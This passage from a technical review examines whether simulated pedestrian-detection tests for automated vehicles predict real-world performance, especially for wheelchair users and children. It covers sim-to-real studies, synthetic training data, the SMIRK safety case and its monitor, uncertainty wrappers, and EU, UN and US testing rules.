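Acuna and colleagues compared translation with feature alignment, which leaves the images unchanged. An extra part of the network measures how much the internal features of simulated images differ from those of unlabelled real ones, and training penalises the difference. They also used the network's confident predictions on real images as training labels. Without adaptation, the IoU between the predicted and true vehicle maps was 10.3%. Translation raised it to 14.3%, and alignment and predicted labels together raised it to 17.8%.

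Their method draws on a mathematical limit for yes-or-no classification:

real error ≤ simulated error + difference between the domains + λ

The difference between the domains measures how much the model's behaviour differs between simulated and real inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single model of the same type could have on both. If λ is large, aligning the domains cannot guarantee a low error on real images. The limit applies to the data as a whole, so the difference between the domains could be small on average but large for wheelchair users. To guarantee a result for each group, a tester would have to estimate the terms separately, using real images of that group.

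### The same scene twice

Training results are only indirect evidence of how well simulated test results carry over to real cameras. A direct check is to run the same unchanged detector on real and simulated versions of the same scene. The survey *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) includes comparisons of this general kind for camera detectors, lidar and whole vehicles.

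The race-car study is a good example because its real and simulated scenes match closely. Huch and colleagues replayed every car's movements in a simulator, using satellite-navigation positions recorded during races in Las Vegas. They trained one detector on the real scans and another on the simulated ones, repeated each training run five times, and averaged the AP.

| Training data | AP on real scans | AP on simulated scans |
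|---|---|---|
| Real | 52.0 | 62.5 |
| Simulated | 38.2 | 96.8 |

The detector trained on real scans scored 10.5 points higher on simulated scans than on real ones, so a simulated test would have overstated its real performance. Huch and colleagues explain that the simulated cars had cleaner outlines and more scan points. Small errors in the real labels may also have lowered its score on the real scans. Adding two centimetres of random noise to the simulated training scans raised the other detector's score on real scans from 38.2 to 41.6, while deleting a fifth of the scan points didn't help. All the targets were the same model of race car, so the study can't show whether the error would differ between groups of objects.

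The lidar detector that Marcus and colleagues trained on KITTI had an AP of 82.9 on KITTI and 43.9 in CARLA with the original bounding boxes. Shortening the boxes raised its CARLA score to 68.3, and a more realistic arrangement of the laser beams raised it to 76.1. The detector didn't change, so the 32-point gain came from the tester's choices about labels and sensors. The KITTI and CARLA scenes weren't matched, so some of the remaining difference may come from the traffic.

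In Yücedağ's results for pedestrians, one lidar detector scored higher in CARLA than on real data, and another scored lower. The first, trained on nuScenes, had a pedestrian AP of 58.0 on nuScenes and 65.5 in CARLA, with the same number of laser channels. The second, trained on recordings from a bus, had 76.9 on the bus data and 70.2 in CARLA. Adding or subtracting a fixed number of points therefore can't turn a CARLA score into a real-world score.

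A detector can get the same score on real and simulated images but miss different people. Suppose it misses 20 of 100 people in the photographs and a different 20 in the simulated copies. Recall is 80% in both, but the simulated results predict none of the real misses. *Instance Performance Difference* (2024) therefore compares the results for each object. If the simulation is good, an object that is hard to detect in the photograph should also be hard to detect in the synthetic version.

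A detector's results can differ somewhat even between two sets of real photographs. *A performance contextualization approach to validating camera models for robot simulation* (2022) therefore measures this difference, using a traffic cone detector, as a baseline for judging the difference between real and simulated images. A test of pedestrian detection would need a separate baseline for each group, since results for a small group vary more by chance.

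Virtual KITTI 2 provides simulated copies of KITTI videos that match the original camera path frame by frame. *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (2026) uses these copies to study three unchanged models, but the models predict steering, drivable road and lane markings, not pedestrians.

### Does the order stay the same?

Detectors can rank differently in simulation and on real data, so simulated scores can be a poor basis for choosing one. In the CARLA-to-KITTI study, the detector trained with CARLA's original boxes had the highest AP in simulation, at 93.2, and the lowest on real data. Among the versions with shortened boxes, the one with simulated reflection strength had the best simulated score but one of the worst real scores. The comparison makes the simulator look somewhat worse than it is, because each version was tested on its own simulated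 data and the original boxes were easier to predict.

In Yücedağ's thesis, a detector trained on simulated 128-channel lidar data from CARLA had a slightly higher AP for cars (96.3) than for pedestrians (95.2) when tested in CARLA. On the real bus data, its AP was only 4.6 for cars, compared with 50.6 for pedestrians. The simulated scores gave no indication that the order would reverse.

The two detectors trained on real recordings were more consistent. Both had a higher AP for pedestrians than for cars, on their own real data and in CARLA. This is encouraging, because population tests also tend to use detectors trained on photographs. But Yücedağ gives only two such comparisons, and the real and simulated rankings would match in both by chance one time in four. Cars and pedestrians also differ far more than adults and children do.

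Parallel Domain, which sells simulation software, has published a comparison that favours its own product. *Protecting our Most Vulnerable* (2025) tested three camera-based pedestrian detectors on 245 frames from the Waymo Open Dataset and on the company's own rendered scenes. Averaged across three measures, the real and simulated results differed by 3 percentage points for YOLOv8, 7 for GLIP and 10 for DINO. Because the difference varies by detector, two detectors with similar scores on real images could reverse rank in simulation. The scenes weren't matched, and the company didn't compare results between groups of people. Independent researchers could check the results on real images, because the Waymo recordings are available to them.

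Testers who lack matching photographs can at least compare simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as genuine only if it occurs in three different simulators. This filters out faults specific to one graphics engine, but simulators can share faults. DiverSim and CARLA, for example, share pedestrian figures.

### Differences between groups of people

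No published study appears to have directly tested whether the gaps in detection between groups of pedestrians are the same in simulated and real images. Pathiraja and colleagues found that detectors performed worse on children than on adults in CARLA, and Li and colleagues found the same in street photographs, but the two studies used different detectors and scenes.

X-World comes closer, because the same COCO-trained network did best on cane users, worse on people without aids and worst on wheelchair users in both simulated and real images. But X-World didn't match the simulated images to the real ones, and two rankings of three groups would agree by chance one time in six.

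Better overall scores don't necessarily mean better detection of small children or people who are sitting down. The simulated pedestrians in *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector*, for example, are all between 1.6 and 1.9 metres tall. That range may be enough to improve the average result at a junction, but it provides no evidence about either group.

Researchers in other fields have begun to compare synthetic and real results for demographic groups directly. Geradts (2026), in *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison*, measured demographic bias with synthetic faces and compared the results with those from real faces. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) tests a disease classifier on 16,761 real images and as many synthetic ones with the same population mix. The classifier's AUROC, for which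 1 is perfect, was 0.9996 on the real images and 0.9985 on the synthetic ones, but a classifier this good leaves little room for the two scores to differ. The study also compares results for each subgroup and finds that the synthetic test's reliability depends on the subgroup's size.

A similar check for pedestrians needs photographs of the groups that are rare in street footage. Enough photographs of children may already exist, since Li and colleagues labelled 591 children. But even if simulated and real results agreed for children, they could still differ for wheelchair users, because the 3D models and movements used to simulate wheelchair users have their own flaws.

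## Does adding missing groups to synthetic training data help?

Training on simulated wheelchair users can make a network much better at detecting real ones. In other experiments, the gains from synthetic training data were small, disappeared once there was enough real data, or came with worse detection of other road users. Results for children are hard to find.

### The repair loop

A developer who finds that a detector misses pedestrians from one group can render more of them, retrain the detector and test it again on new scenes. Engineers already do something similar on real roads. *Adversarial Appearance Learning in Augmented Cityscapes for Pedestrian Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Savkin, Lapotre and colleagues, 2025) describes how they film new situations, label the footage and train the model further on it. This works poorly for rare groups. More driving in the same places may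 not help, because most driving datasets come from regions with predominantly Caucasian populations, as Iñiguez de Gordoa and colleagues point out.

*Deflating Dataset Bias Using Synthetic Data Augmentation*, by Jaipuria, Zhang and colleagues at Ford, covers the whole process, from finding a network's weaknesses to retesting it, but for lane markings instead of pedestrians. An existing network did worst on lines that were faint, in shadow or hidden by other vehicles. The team rendered 88,880 road images with varied sunlight, traffic and wear, and replaced some of the real training images with them, keeping the total the same. They then tested the network on a different real dataset.

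The F-measure, which combines precision and recall, rose from 49.8% after training on real images alone to 66.9% when 30% of the training images were simulated. It reached 69.7% with simulated images that a translation network had made more realistic, but fell to 4.0% with only untranslated simulated images. The simulated and test images all showed highways in daylight, so part of the gain may come from that similarity.

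The final test can overstate recall if it includes scenes the detector has trained on. This can easily happen when developers add the scenes in which the detector failed to the training data, because those scenes show exactly what it misses. Suppose a detector finds 600 of 1,000 simulated wheelchair users, and the developer adds the 400 failed scenes to the training data. The new detector might find 950 people in the old test, largely because it has memorized those scenes, but only 650 in 1,000 new ones. A developer who reused the old test would report a recall of 95%, although recall on new scenes is 65%.

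Test scenes that merely resemble the training data can mislead too. In *Synthetic Examples Improve Generalization for Rare Classes*, Beery, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a network to identify animals photographed by automatic cameras in the wild. The training images came from even days, and one set of test images came from odd days at the same sites. Animals tend to repeat their routines, so almost every deer in this test closely resembled one in the training data. Adding simulated deer to the training data made the network worse on these images but better on deer at new sites. A developer who tested only at the familiar sites would have dropped the simulated deer, even though they helped at new ones.

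A fresh test needs new streets and new pedestrian assets, because rendering another crowd from the same CARLA town and assets is like photographing the same site on another day. A developer who repeats the test-and-repair cycle several times also needs a final test set that isn't used to choose between repairs, since the best-scoring repair may have scored well by chance.

Some published results don't meet this standard. Luna Romero, Gouveia and de Souza (2026), in *Enhancing Semantic Segmentation for Urban Accessibility Using High-Fidelity Synthetic Data*, report an IoU of 0.94 for motorised wheelchairs and describe their results for all 22 object types as good enough for deployment. But their training and test images came from the same set of 5,036 rendered images. The score shows that the network learned to recognise the wheelchairs in that virtual city, but doesn't measure how well it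 recognises real ones.

### Simulated wheelchairs, real wheelchair users

The best evidence that synthetic data can help a missing group comes from Huang, Pei and colleagues' *WheelPose* (2024). They wanted to improve pose estimation (finding a person's joints in an image), but the network they used also draws a box around each person.

Researchers began with 100 recorded human movements and 100 similar ones that a generative model produced from text descriptions. They fixed each figure's legs to a wheelchair, added small random leg movements, and rendered the figures in the Unity game engine with varied bodies, lighting and backgrounds. A training set of 70,000 images took about half a day to make on a desktop computer.

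Thirteen wheelchair users rated generated and recorded movements from 1 to 7 for how easy each one was and how often they made it. The generated movements averaged 4.98 for ease and 4.51 for frequency, slightly higher than the recorded ones. The participants saw moving skeletons rather than finished images, so the ratings don't show whether the rendered people look real.

Removing the lowest-rated 10% of the generated movements gave a box AP of 69.4, compared with 69.0 after removing a random 10%. Repeated training runs of a similar network differed from their average by up to 0.2, so the 0.4-point gain is barely distinguishable from chance.

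The team tested the networks on 2,464 real images of wheelchair users from 84 YouTube videos. The table shows the AP for boxes.

| Extra training images | AP, averaged over IoU thresholds | AP at IoU 0.5 | AP at IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 71.5 | 28.5 |
| Simulated people without wheelchairs | 31.0 | 63.6 | 25.1 |
| Simulated wheelchair users | 69.5 | 90.8 | 82.8 |

Training on simulated people without wheelchairs made the network slightly worse, so the improvement came from the simulated wheelchair users and not from synthetic images in general. The X-World experiments did not include this comparison.

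Much of the gain came from more accurate bounding boxes. The original network often cut off part of the person, which explains why AP rose by 54 points at the strict threshold but only 19, still a large gain, at the lenient one. But AP for the smallest figures rose only from 0 to 3.2, and a distant wheelchair user would appear about that size in a car's camera. Pose estimation improved less than the boxes did, from 63.1 to 67.9.

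The retrained network also made new mistakes. It sometimes detected a person in an empty wheelchair, and it predicted legs for wheelchair users who had none. It detected hips less often, probably because the wheelchair hides them. Every test image contained a wheelchair user, so the results don't show whether the network became worse at finding people on an ordinary pavement.

Zhang and colleagues also report results for other road users. They trained Mask R-CNN on their real X-World images, with and without the simulated ones, and measured AP on real images.

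| Training after COCO | Wheelchair users | People without aids | Cane users | Riders | Four-wheeled vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real X-World images | 28.2 | 39.0 | 57.6 | 17.6 | 47.6 |
| Simulated X-World images | 5.1 | 9.2 | 19.9 | 0.0 | 12.9 |
| Both | 30.3 | 38.5 | 55.7 | 9.5 | 42.9 |

Adding simulated data raised AP by about two points for wheelchair users but lowered it by about eight for riders, such as cyclists. Zhang and colleagues show examples in which the network mistakes a rider for a wheelchair user, which may explain part of the drop. For a network pretrained on Cityscapes instead of COCO, AP rose from 29.4 to 30.0 for wheelchair users and from 0 to 4.0 for riders, but fell from 45.7 to 43.4 for vehicles. The real dataset is small, so changes of a point or two could be due to chance.

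The gain for wheelchair users was far smaller than in *WheelPose*, probably because the network had already trained on real images of wheelchair users. Those images alone had raised its AP from 22.5 to 28.2.

### When real examples are scarce

In experiments with rare road objects, simulated images helped less as the number of real ones grew. Bu, Zhang and colleagues, in *CARLA Simulated Data for Rare Road Object Detection*, trained a detector to find pedestrian crossings in real street photographs. They varied the number of real crossings in the training data and measured average precision (AP) with and without 20,000 added crossings from CARLA.

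| Real crossings in training | Real images only | Real and CARLA images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 11.7 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 16.2 |
| 120 | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| 600 | 25.9 | 26.3 |
| 2,000 | 34.4 | 35.5 |
| 5,122 | 41.7 | 40.1 |

Bu and colleagues found that when the training data had only 20 real crossings, adding simulated ones helped about as much as adding another 100 real ones would have. With 600 or more real crossings, the simulated ones made little difference, and they regard changes of a few points as insignificant. Their results for fire hydrants were less consistent. Average precision was only a third as high when they didn't vary the weather, camera position and other features of the CARLA scenes.

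The hydrant detector's most common false alarms were people. Bu and colleagues attribute this to CARLA's poor simulation of people, so its simulated people may also be poor training data for a pedestrian detector. The large gain from 20 examples may not apply to pedestrians either, because a detector that was never trained on wheelchair users has still learned about heads and arms from other people, while one trained on only 20 crossings has learned little about crossings.

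Too much synthetic data for one group can also increase errors for other groups. Beery and colleagues had only 44 real deer in their training data. Adding 100,000 simulated images cut the error for deer at new sites by 39% and raised it for other animals by less than 0.5%. With 1.4 million, the error for deer fell by 88%, but the average error for the other animals rose by 13% because the network had become biased towards predicting deer. A pedestrian detector has one category for everyone, so it wouldn't confuse adults with children in this way, but it might mistake prams and shopping trolleys for people if nearly all its training examples were simulated wheelchair users.

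### New faces on the same body

Rendering more pedestrians from a group is of limited use if the catalogue has only a few figures. *Generative Texture Diversification of 3D Pedestrians for Robust Autonomous Driving Perception* describes a way to turn one 3D pedestrian into many by changing the face texture, the flat image wrapped around the 3D shape. The researchers trained StyleGAN2, an image generator, on 24,000 face textures and used it to create new ones.

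The generator represents each face as a code of 512 numbers. To control features such as age or a beard, the researchers generated 5,000 faces, had another network label them, and found the direction in which the code changes as the feature becomes stronger. They then edit a face by moving its code that way:

new code = old code + α × direction

A large α distorts the face, so they take smaller steps when the face already has the feature, and they pull the code towards that of an average face. They filter out textures with odd colours or uneven lighting, then fit the new head to the existing body.

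For YOLOv7 detectors trained from scratch, adding 6,000 synthetic frames to 6,000 real ones raised pedestrian AP from 88.0 to 91.7 on KITTI and from 67.3 to 70.0 on BDD100K. In each case, the real training frames came from the same dataset as the test frames. When synthetic frames replaced half of the real ones, AP fell to 45.1 on KITTI. On BDD100K, where this test used 8,000 frames, it fell from 68.7 to 54.9.

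The researchers conclude that the gains come from diversity and not just from more images. But with the number of images held constant, synthetic frames helped only on a dataset the detector hadn't trained on. Replacing half the KITTI frames with synthetic ones raised AP on BDD100K from 11.1 to 18.4, which is still very low. Replacing half the BDD100K frames raised AP on KITTI from 49.0 to 50.8. The second gain is weak evidence that synthetic frames help, because they also report an AP of 64.1 on KITTI for a detector trained on fewer BDD100K frames.

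The results also don't show that the new faces helped, because the study doesn't include a comparison with synthetic frames in which every pedestrian has the original face. Any effect is likely to be small, since a face 20 centimetres high and 20 metres away is only about 10 pixels tall for a camera with a focal length of 960 pixels. The study doesn't compare groups of people either.

Synthetic data made 3D detection from laser scans worse. AP fell from 48.0 to 45.2 on KITTI and from 34.4 to 27.5 on Audi's A2D2 dataset. New faces were unlikely to help because the detector relies on body shape, which they don't change.

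### Rendered people in real streets

Savkin and colleagues added one to five rendered pedestrians to each of the 2,975 real street photographs in the Cityscapes training set. They used distances measured by the dataset's stereo camera to find the ground and the free space, so that no pedestrian was placed inside a car or a tree.

They then used a generative adversarial network to match the figures to the light and colours of the photographs. In this network, a generator alters the picture and a discriminator is trained to distinguish the result from real pictures. An ordinary discriminator can identify the altered pictures because they contain too many people, so the generator learns to erase the added pedestrians, leaving labels with nobody in them. The team solved this by using two discriminators, one that receives only the people and one that receives only the rest of the picture.

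Training on the altered photographs raised Mask R-CNN's AP for people on real Cityscapes images from 33.0 to 35.6, and from 67.7 to 74.2 at an IoU threshold of 0.5. The segmentation network DeepLabv3's IoU for people rose only from 77.1 to 77.3, and its average over all object types fell by 0.3 points.

The method would suit the repair loop because a developer could insert wheelchair users or children into streets where the detector has to work. Savkin and colleagues inserted pedestrians in general and don't report results by group, so it is unclear whether detection of a small group would improve as much.

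### Children and simpler remedies

None of these experiments gives a score for children. *Expecting the Unexpected* (2017) mentions children playing in the street as a reason to train on synthetic pedestrians. It introduces Precarious Pedestrians, a set of real images of people in dangerous situations, but an overall score on such a set wouldn't separate children from other pedestrians, such as adults on skateboards. *WheelPose* leaves out children aged ten and under. Even if its texture generator produced a child's face, the body would stay the same height.

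Rendering more children may also be the wrong fix. If a detector misses children mainly because they appear small in the image, adding more distant adults might help just as much. A developer could test this by training one detector on extra children and another on extra adults of the same height in pixels, then comparing the two on photographs of children.

A fair test of synthetic data would also compare it with showing the detector the few real examples more often, which takes almost no extra work. The X-World, texture and Cityscapes experiments don't include this comparison. Repetition would probably help less than synthetic data, since it didn't help the rarest group in Pan and colleagues' bird experiment.

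Bu and colleagues compared CARLA images with images made by pasting cut-out fire hydrants onto background photographs. For medium-sized hydrants, CARLA gave better results on all three real test sets, with an AP of 37.5 against 14.8 on street photographs. In a test on Pittsburgh hydrants of mixed sizes, the pasted images did slightly better, at 24.8 against 21.5. Making a thousand pasted images took 20 minutes, compared with four hours in CARLA.

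### Diverse data that represents nobody

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, warn of "diversity-washing", in which synthetic data only superficially addresses criticism that a dataset leaves groups out. One example they give is Microsoft's FaceSynthetics, which contains 100,000 artificial faces made from 511 scans of real people. Only 30 of the scans show Black men, and several other groups have even fewer. They also asked a commercial face generator to choose race at random. The results looked diverse at first glance, but most of the people were white.

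Their examples come from face recognition, where legitimising the technology can do harm by expanding surveillance. That concern is weaker for a pedestrian detector, since most people would want a car to detect them, but the danger of false confidence is just as great. *WheelPose* can draw on 8,750 different human figures, but it has only one wheelchair model and all of its figures have four limbs. The trained network predicted legs on people who had none, which shows what such an omission can do. In the texture study, only 35 of the training faces belonged to people in their seventies, so a synthetic crowd of a thousand elderly pedestrians could be variations on very few real faces.

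Whitney and Norman also object that synthetic data can bypass consent. The US Federal Trade Commission has made companies delete models trained on deceptively collected data. Such orders are harder to enforce when nobody can trace a synthetic face back to the people whose photographs helped produce it.

The main argument for synthetic data is that real data on small groups are expensive and intrusive to collect. Zhang and colleagues call the cost of studies with disabled participants prohibitive and note that researchers rarely share the data because of privacy concerns. Huang and colleagues say that wheelchair users may have trouble travelling to a laboratory or moving around its equipment, and that some poses could be dangerous for them. Filming near-accidents with vulnerable people would also be unethical.

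Huang and colleagues accept that their method could further exclude disabled people if it replaced real data collection, and they recommend using both synthetic and real data. The 13 wheelchair users who judged the movements had some influence over the data, but all of them had spinal cord injuries. Two further participants, both amputees, said the skeleton should match their own bodies, which the current version can't do.

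The cost of real data is a good reason to train on synthetic people, but a much weaker reason to test only on them. *WheelPose* used 70,000 synthetic images for training and fewer than 2,500 real ones for testing. Even a test set that small involves real people, and taking frames from YouTube spares them a laboratory visit but uses their images without asking for consent.

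## What can simulated population tests contribute to a safety case?

A simulated population test can show that a system fails for one group of people, which may be enough to reject a claim that the system is safe. A good result is weaker evidence because it applies only to the pedestrians and conditions in the simulator.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer starts with a broad claim, such as "the car brakes for pedestrians", divides it into narrower claims, and supports each with test results or other evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's summary of new UN rules, explains that the rules rely on such an argument rather than a single pass mark. Manufacturers therefore have a lot of freedom to decide which groups of pedestrians need a separate claim.

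### What SMIRK has to do

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete safety case for the pedestrian detector in SMIRK, an open-source emergency braking system. SMIRK runs only in the simulator ESI Pro-SiVIC, and the team warns against using it in a real vehicle. They followed AMLAS, a six-stage procedure from the University of York that produces 34 pieces of evidence.

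The stated use is limited to a car driving at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. When the radar detects an object that the car would hit in less than four seconds, a YOLOv5s detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a monitor checks the result before the car brakes.

The car could miss a pedestrian, or it could brake suddenly for something else, which the team calls ghost braking. To limit both dangers, the team requires the detector to find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres and miss no more than 7% within 50 metres. It may raise false alarms in at most 0.1% of images. In 99% of five-image sequences, it must miss the pedestrian no more than once. The 80-metre limit is sensible because a car at 70 km/h travels about 78 metres in four seconds.

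The detector must also work for pedestrians of any size and appearance, in any upright pose. The word "upright" excludes people who are sitting or lying down, so the stated use doesn't cover wheelchair users. SMIRK's safety case can therefore be complete without evidence about them.

### A child in the test but not in training

Borg and colleagues used eight pedestrian figures from the simulator's catalogue. Six are adults in casual, business casual or business clothes, and the others are a boy and a male construction worker. Each figure appeared in the same 616 scenarios. In 560 of them, the figure crosses the road, from either side, at four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, it moves along the road, towards or away from the car.

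The team wanted the data to be fair by age and gender. In the full dataset, 12.5% of the scenarios show a child, 50% a man and 37.5% a woman. These shares roughly match those among pedestrians killed in accidents in Sweden, with somewhat more women. But the team used only three figures for training, two men and a woman. Two more adults appeared in the developers' tests. The remaining three, a businesswoman, the construction worker and the boy, appeared only in the final verification, done by engineers who had not built the detector.

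The detector therefore trained on no children, although they made up 12.5% of the dataset, so the verification tested an extreme population shift. The detector did well within the stated use. With the monitor switched on, it found the boy in 99.4% of the images within 80 metres. Beyond that distance it found him in only 76%, and he accounted for 4,035 of its 4,045 misses. Borg and colleagues attribute this to how few pixels he covers.

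These results come from almost 70,000 images of one boy, so they are weak evidence about children with other builds and clothes. They also can't show whether the radar is worse at detecting children, because the team gave every pedestrian the same radar signature.

### How the monitor decides what is strange

SMIRK's monitor is meant to catch out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. Its main part is an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and then tries to rebuild the picture from that code. It tends to rebuild familiar pictures well and unfamiliar ones badly.

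After the detector draws a box around a supposed pedestrian, the program cuts out the contents and stretches them to a standard shape. The autoencoder reduces this picture to 1,024 numbers, about 3% of its original size, and rebuilds it. The program then averages the squared differences between the two versions. If the result is above 0.004, it rejects the object and the car doesn't brake. Otherwise, the program applies a last check of simple rules, such as that pedestrians can't be in midair, before the car brakes.

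The monitor ignores objects less than 10 metres away because it was unreliable at close range. Once it rejects an object, that object stays rejected regardless of later images.

To test the monitor, the team sent plain shapes across the road. The monitor rejected every cube and pyramid in the verification images, and false alarms within 80 metres fell from 0.21% to 0.015% of images, which is below the limit. But it also rejected real pedestrians. The table gives the misses at all distances, based on roughly 67,500 images of each figure.

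| Figure | Misses, detector alone | Misses, detector and monitor | Recall with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesswoman | 74 | 87 | 99.9% |
| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 | 96.2% |
| Boy | 4,126 | 4,329 | 93.6% |

Of the 2,762 misses the monitor added, 2,546 were of the construction worker. The paper lists him only as the "male" group and doesn't explain the result, but his work clothes may have differed too much from the casual and business wear of the three adults used to train the autoencoder.

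All the added misses were within 50 metres, where the detector and monitor together missed 3.2% of pedestrians, below the limit of 7%. The three figures went through the same scenarios, so each should appear in about 30,000 of the images at that range. On that estimate, the monitor's rejections alone account for more than 8% of the construction worker's images, so the system would exceed the limit for him, although it meets it for the three figures combined. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for the boy, whom they considered the hardest case, but report no such check for the worker.

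The monitor also raised the share of five-image sequences with more than one miss from 0.13% to 2.3%. The team counts this as a pass because their results table uses a limit of 3%, but the written requirement sets the limit at 1%.

Tests of the whole braking system did not expose the problem. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23. Only four of those scenarios included the construction worker. If the system failed to brake for him in one in twelve scenarios, it would still brake in all four about 70% of the time.

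### Why a rare person can look familiar

The monitor rejected the boy in only 203 images that the detector had got right, about 0.3% of the total, although neither network had trained on a child. Stretching each box to a standard shape removes most of the size difference between a child and an adult, leaving a figure with a head, arms and legs that the autoencoder can rebuild.

A low rebuilding error therefore doesn't show that the detector is reliable for that kind of person, because the monitor only examines people the detector has already found. Suppose a detector finds 95% of adults and 70% of children, and the monitor accepts every child detected. The monitor would give no warning that the detector misses 30% of children.

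When the monitor rejects an unfamiliar person, SMIRK cancels the braking, which makes the outcome worse. The team considers this acceptable because a human driver is in control and ghost braking can kill. A driverless car would need a different response to unfamiliar objects, such as slowing down.

A developer could use simulated population tests to count, for each group, the people such a monitor wrongly rejects and the people the detector misses without a warning. The shapes also need more variety. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their scenes contain only scripted objects, so SMIRK never had to distinguish a pedestrian from a bin or a bush. They did not analyse how the argument would apply to a real vehicle, but expect the requirements to change less than the evidence on data and deployment.

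### Estimating the chance of an error

An uncertainty wrapper estimates how likely the detector is to be wrong in the current situation, rather than accepting or rejecting an object. In *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates*, Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs (2022) built wrappers for a YOLOv3 detector trained on COCO and tested them on CARLA pedestrians crossing the road up to 25 metres from the car.

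The wrapper treats the detector as a black box and uses facts about the situation, such as distance, rain and how much of the person is hidden. A decision tree sorts situations into groups with similar error rates. One group might contain people more than 15 metres away in heavy rain. The researchers then run the detector on a separate set of calibration images and count its errors in each group. They raise each error rate slightly to allow for chance, using a confidence level of 99.99%.

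To build the tree, Gerber and colleagues used about 1.2 million examples with evenly varied weather, which gives the tree many examples of rare conditions. For calibration, they used about 400,000 examples with weather sampled from ten years of German records, because the error rates have to reflect the conditions a car would meet in Germany. The paper describes no similar step for matching the mix of pedestrians to a real street.

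They evaluated the wrappers on another 400,000 examples with the same weather mix. Their main measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted chance of an error and the outcome (1 for an error, 0 for none), so lower scores are better. The decision tree scored 0.122, and almost none of that came from underestimating the detector's errors.

The team hoped to improve on the tree because its estimate can jump when a pedestrian moves from 14.9 to 15.1 metres away. All five alternatives gave smoother estimates, and one, a random forest, scored slightly better, at 0.119. But every alternative underestimated the errors far more than the tree did, which is a serious fault in a safety system.

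### When the calibration mix is wrong

The tree's good result holds for the mix on which the team calibrated it. They did not test it on another mix, but a simple example shows how it could fail. Suppose one group in the tree contains unobstructed pedestrians 10 to 15 metres away in light rain. The detector misses 4% of the adults in this group and 20% of the children. If 5% of the people in the calibration images are children, the measured error rate is

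0.95 × 4% + 0.05 × 20% = 4.8%

Outside a school where 60% of the pedestrians are children, the true rate is

0.40 × 4% + 0.60 × 20% = 13.6%

The wrapper would still report 4.8%, plus an allowance for random variation in which examples were drawn from the calibration mix. With 40,000 independent calibration examples in the group, that allowance raises the figure only to about 5.2% at a 99.99% confidence level. More examples with the same mix would only bring the estimate closer to 4.8%.

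Adding age to the tree would separate the two rates, and a simulator can supply the age labels. Gerber and colleagues, for example, recorded each pedestrian's type. On the road, however, the car would have to estimate a person's age from the same camera image it uses for detection, which it can't do for someone it hasn't detected.

A developer could instead use the error rate of the worst group, which is 20% in this example. That figure is safe for any mix of the groups tested, provided that each group's error rate stays the same, but it would make the car more cautious around adults than necessary. The wrapper can also check whether the car is within its intended area of use, for instance by GPS. A developer who had calibrated only on city-centre crowds could exclude school streets from that area, but only after recognising that the people there are different.

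A simulated test contributes an error rate for each group. For a real car, the developer would still have to show that those rates hold for real cameras.

### What regulators ask of a simulator

The European Union has detailed requirements for using simulation in the approval of driverless vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which is in force and was last amended in March 2026, allows simulated evidence alongside track and road tests but does not allow approval based on simulation alone.

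Manufacturers who use simulation must show that it is credible. They have to document the simulator's assumptions and limits, the data behind it, and the skills of the people who use it. They must check the code for errors and find out which settings affect the results most. They then compare simulated and real results on measures chosen in advance, such as the detection rate, and justify how much disagreement they will tolerate. If the results remain uncertain, they have to add safety margins. The authority may run its own physical tests.

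The outcome defines which uses the simulator is acceptable for. On a strict reading, a manufacturer that compared simulated and real detection only for adults could not rely on the simulator for children. But the section on credibility doesn't require separate comparisons by age, disability or skin tone. A manufacturer might therefore meet it by showing that the overall detection rate in simulation matches the real one, even if the simulator gets the difference between two groups wrong.

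The UN rules are similar in approach but not yet binding. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted them as two texts on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One is a UN Regulation, which the United Nations (2026) sent to the participating countries on 30 July. It takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so in December 2026 it is still a draft.

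The other is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries put into effect through their own laws. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposal would require manufacturers to present a safety case, test virtually, on a track and on real roads, and monitor their vehicles after launch. A June amendment listed by GlobalAutoRegs would also make them document the scope and limitations of each simulator. A separate United Nations regulation on driver control assistance, which covers cars in which a human driver remains responsible, has its own annex on the credibility of simulation.

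### Which pedestrians the required tests include

The EU regulation's minimum list of tests describes pedestrians by how they move. The car must avoid a pedestrian who is standing in the lane, crossing at 5 km/h, walking along the lane or swerving within it. In a car park, it must also cope with a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle. The list doesn't mention children or wheelchair users. Authorities can vary the type of target and ask for further scenarios, so they could require a test with a wheelchair, but the list doesn't oblige them to.

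The March 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), takes account of size for cars that park themselves. The manufacturer must specify the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Testers place this object around the parked car and at various points on its route, including behind a curve and on ramps. This could be a good test of whether the system detects small children, but the manufacturer chooses the size. It also doesn't cover wheelchair users, who may be hard to detect more because of their outline than their size.

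In the United States, Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard No. 127 requires automatic emergency braking for pedestrians on new cars and light trucks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued the standard in 2024 with an original deadline of September 2029, so it doesn't yet bind manufacturers. The track tests use adult and child mannequins, but the child appears only in daylight, running out from behind parked cars. Leaving children out of the tests in the dark is a significant omission because Li and colleagues found a larger gap between children and adults at night than by day. No test includes a wheelchair. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and can use simulation to prepare, but the agency checks compliance on a physical track.

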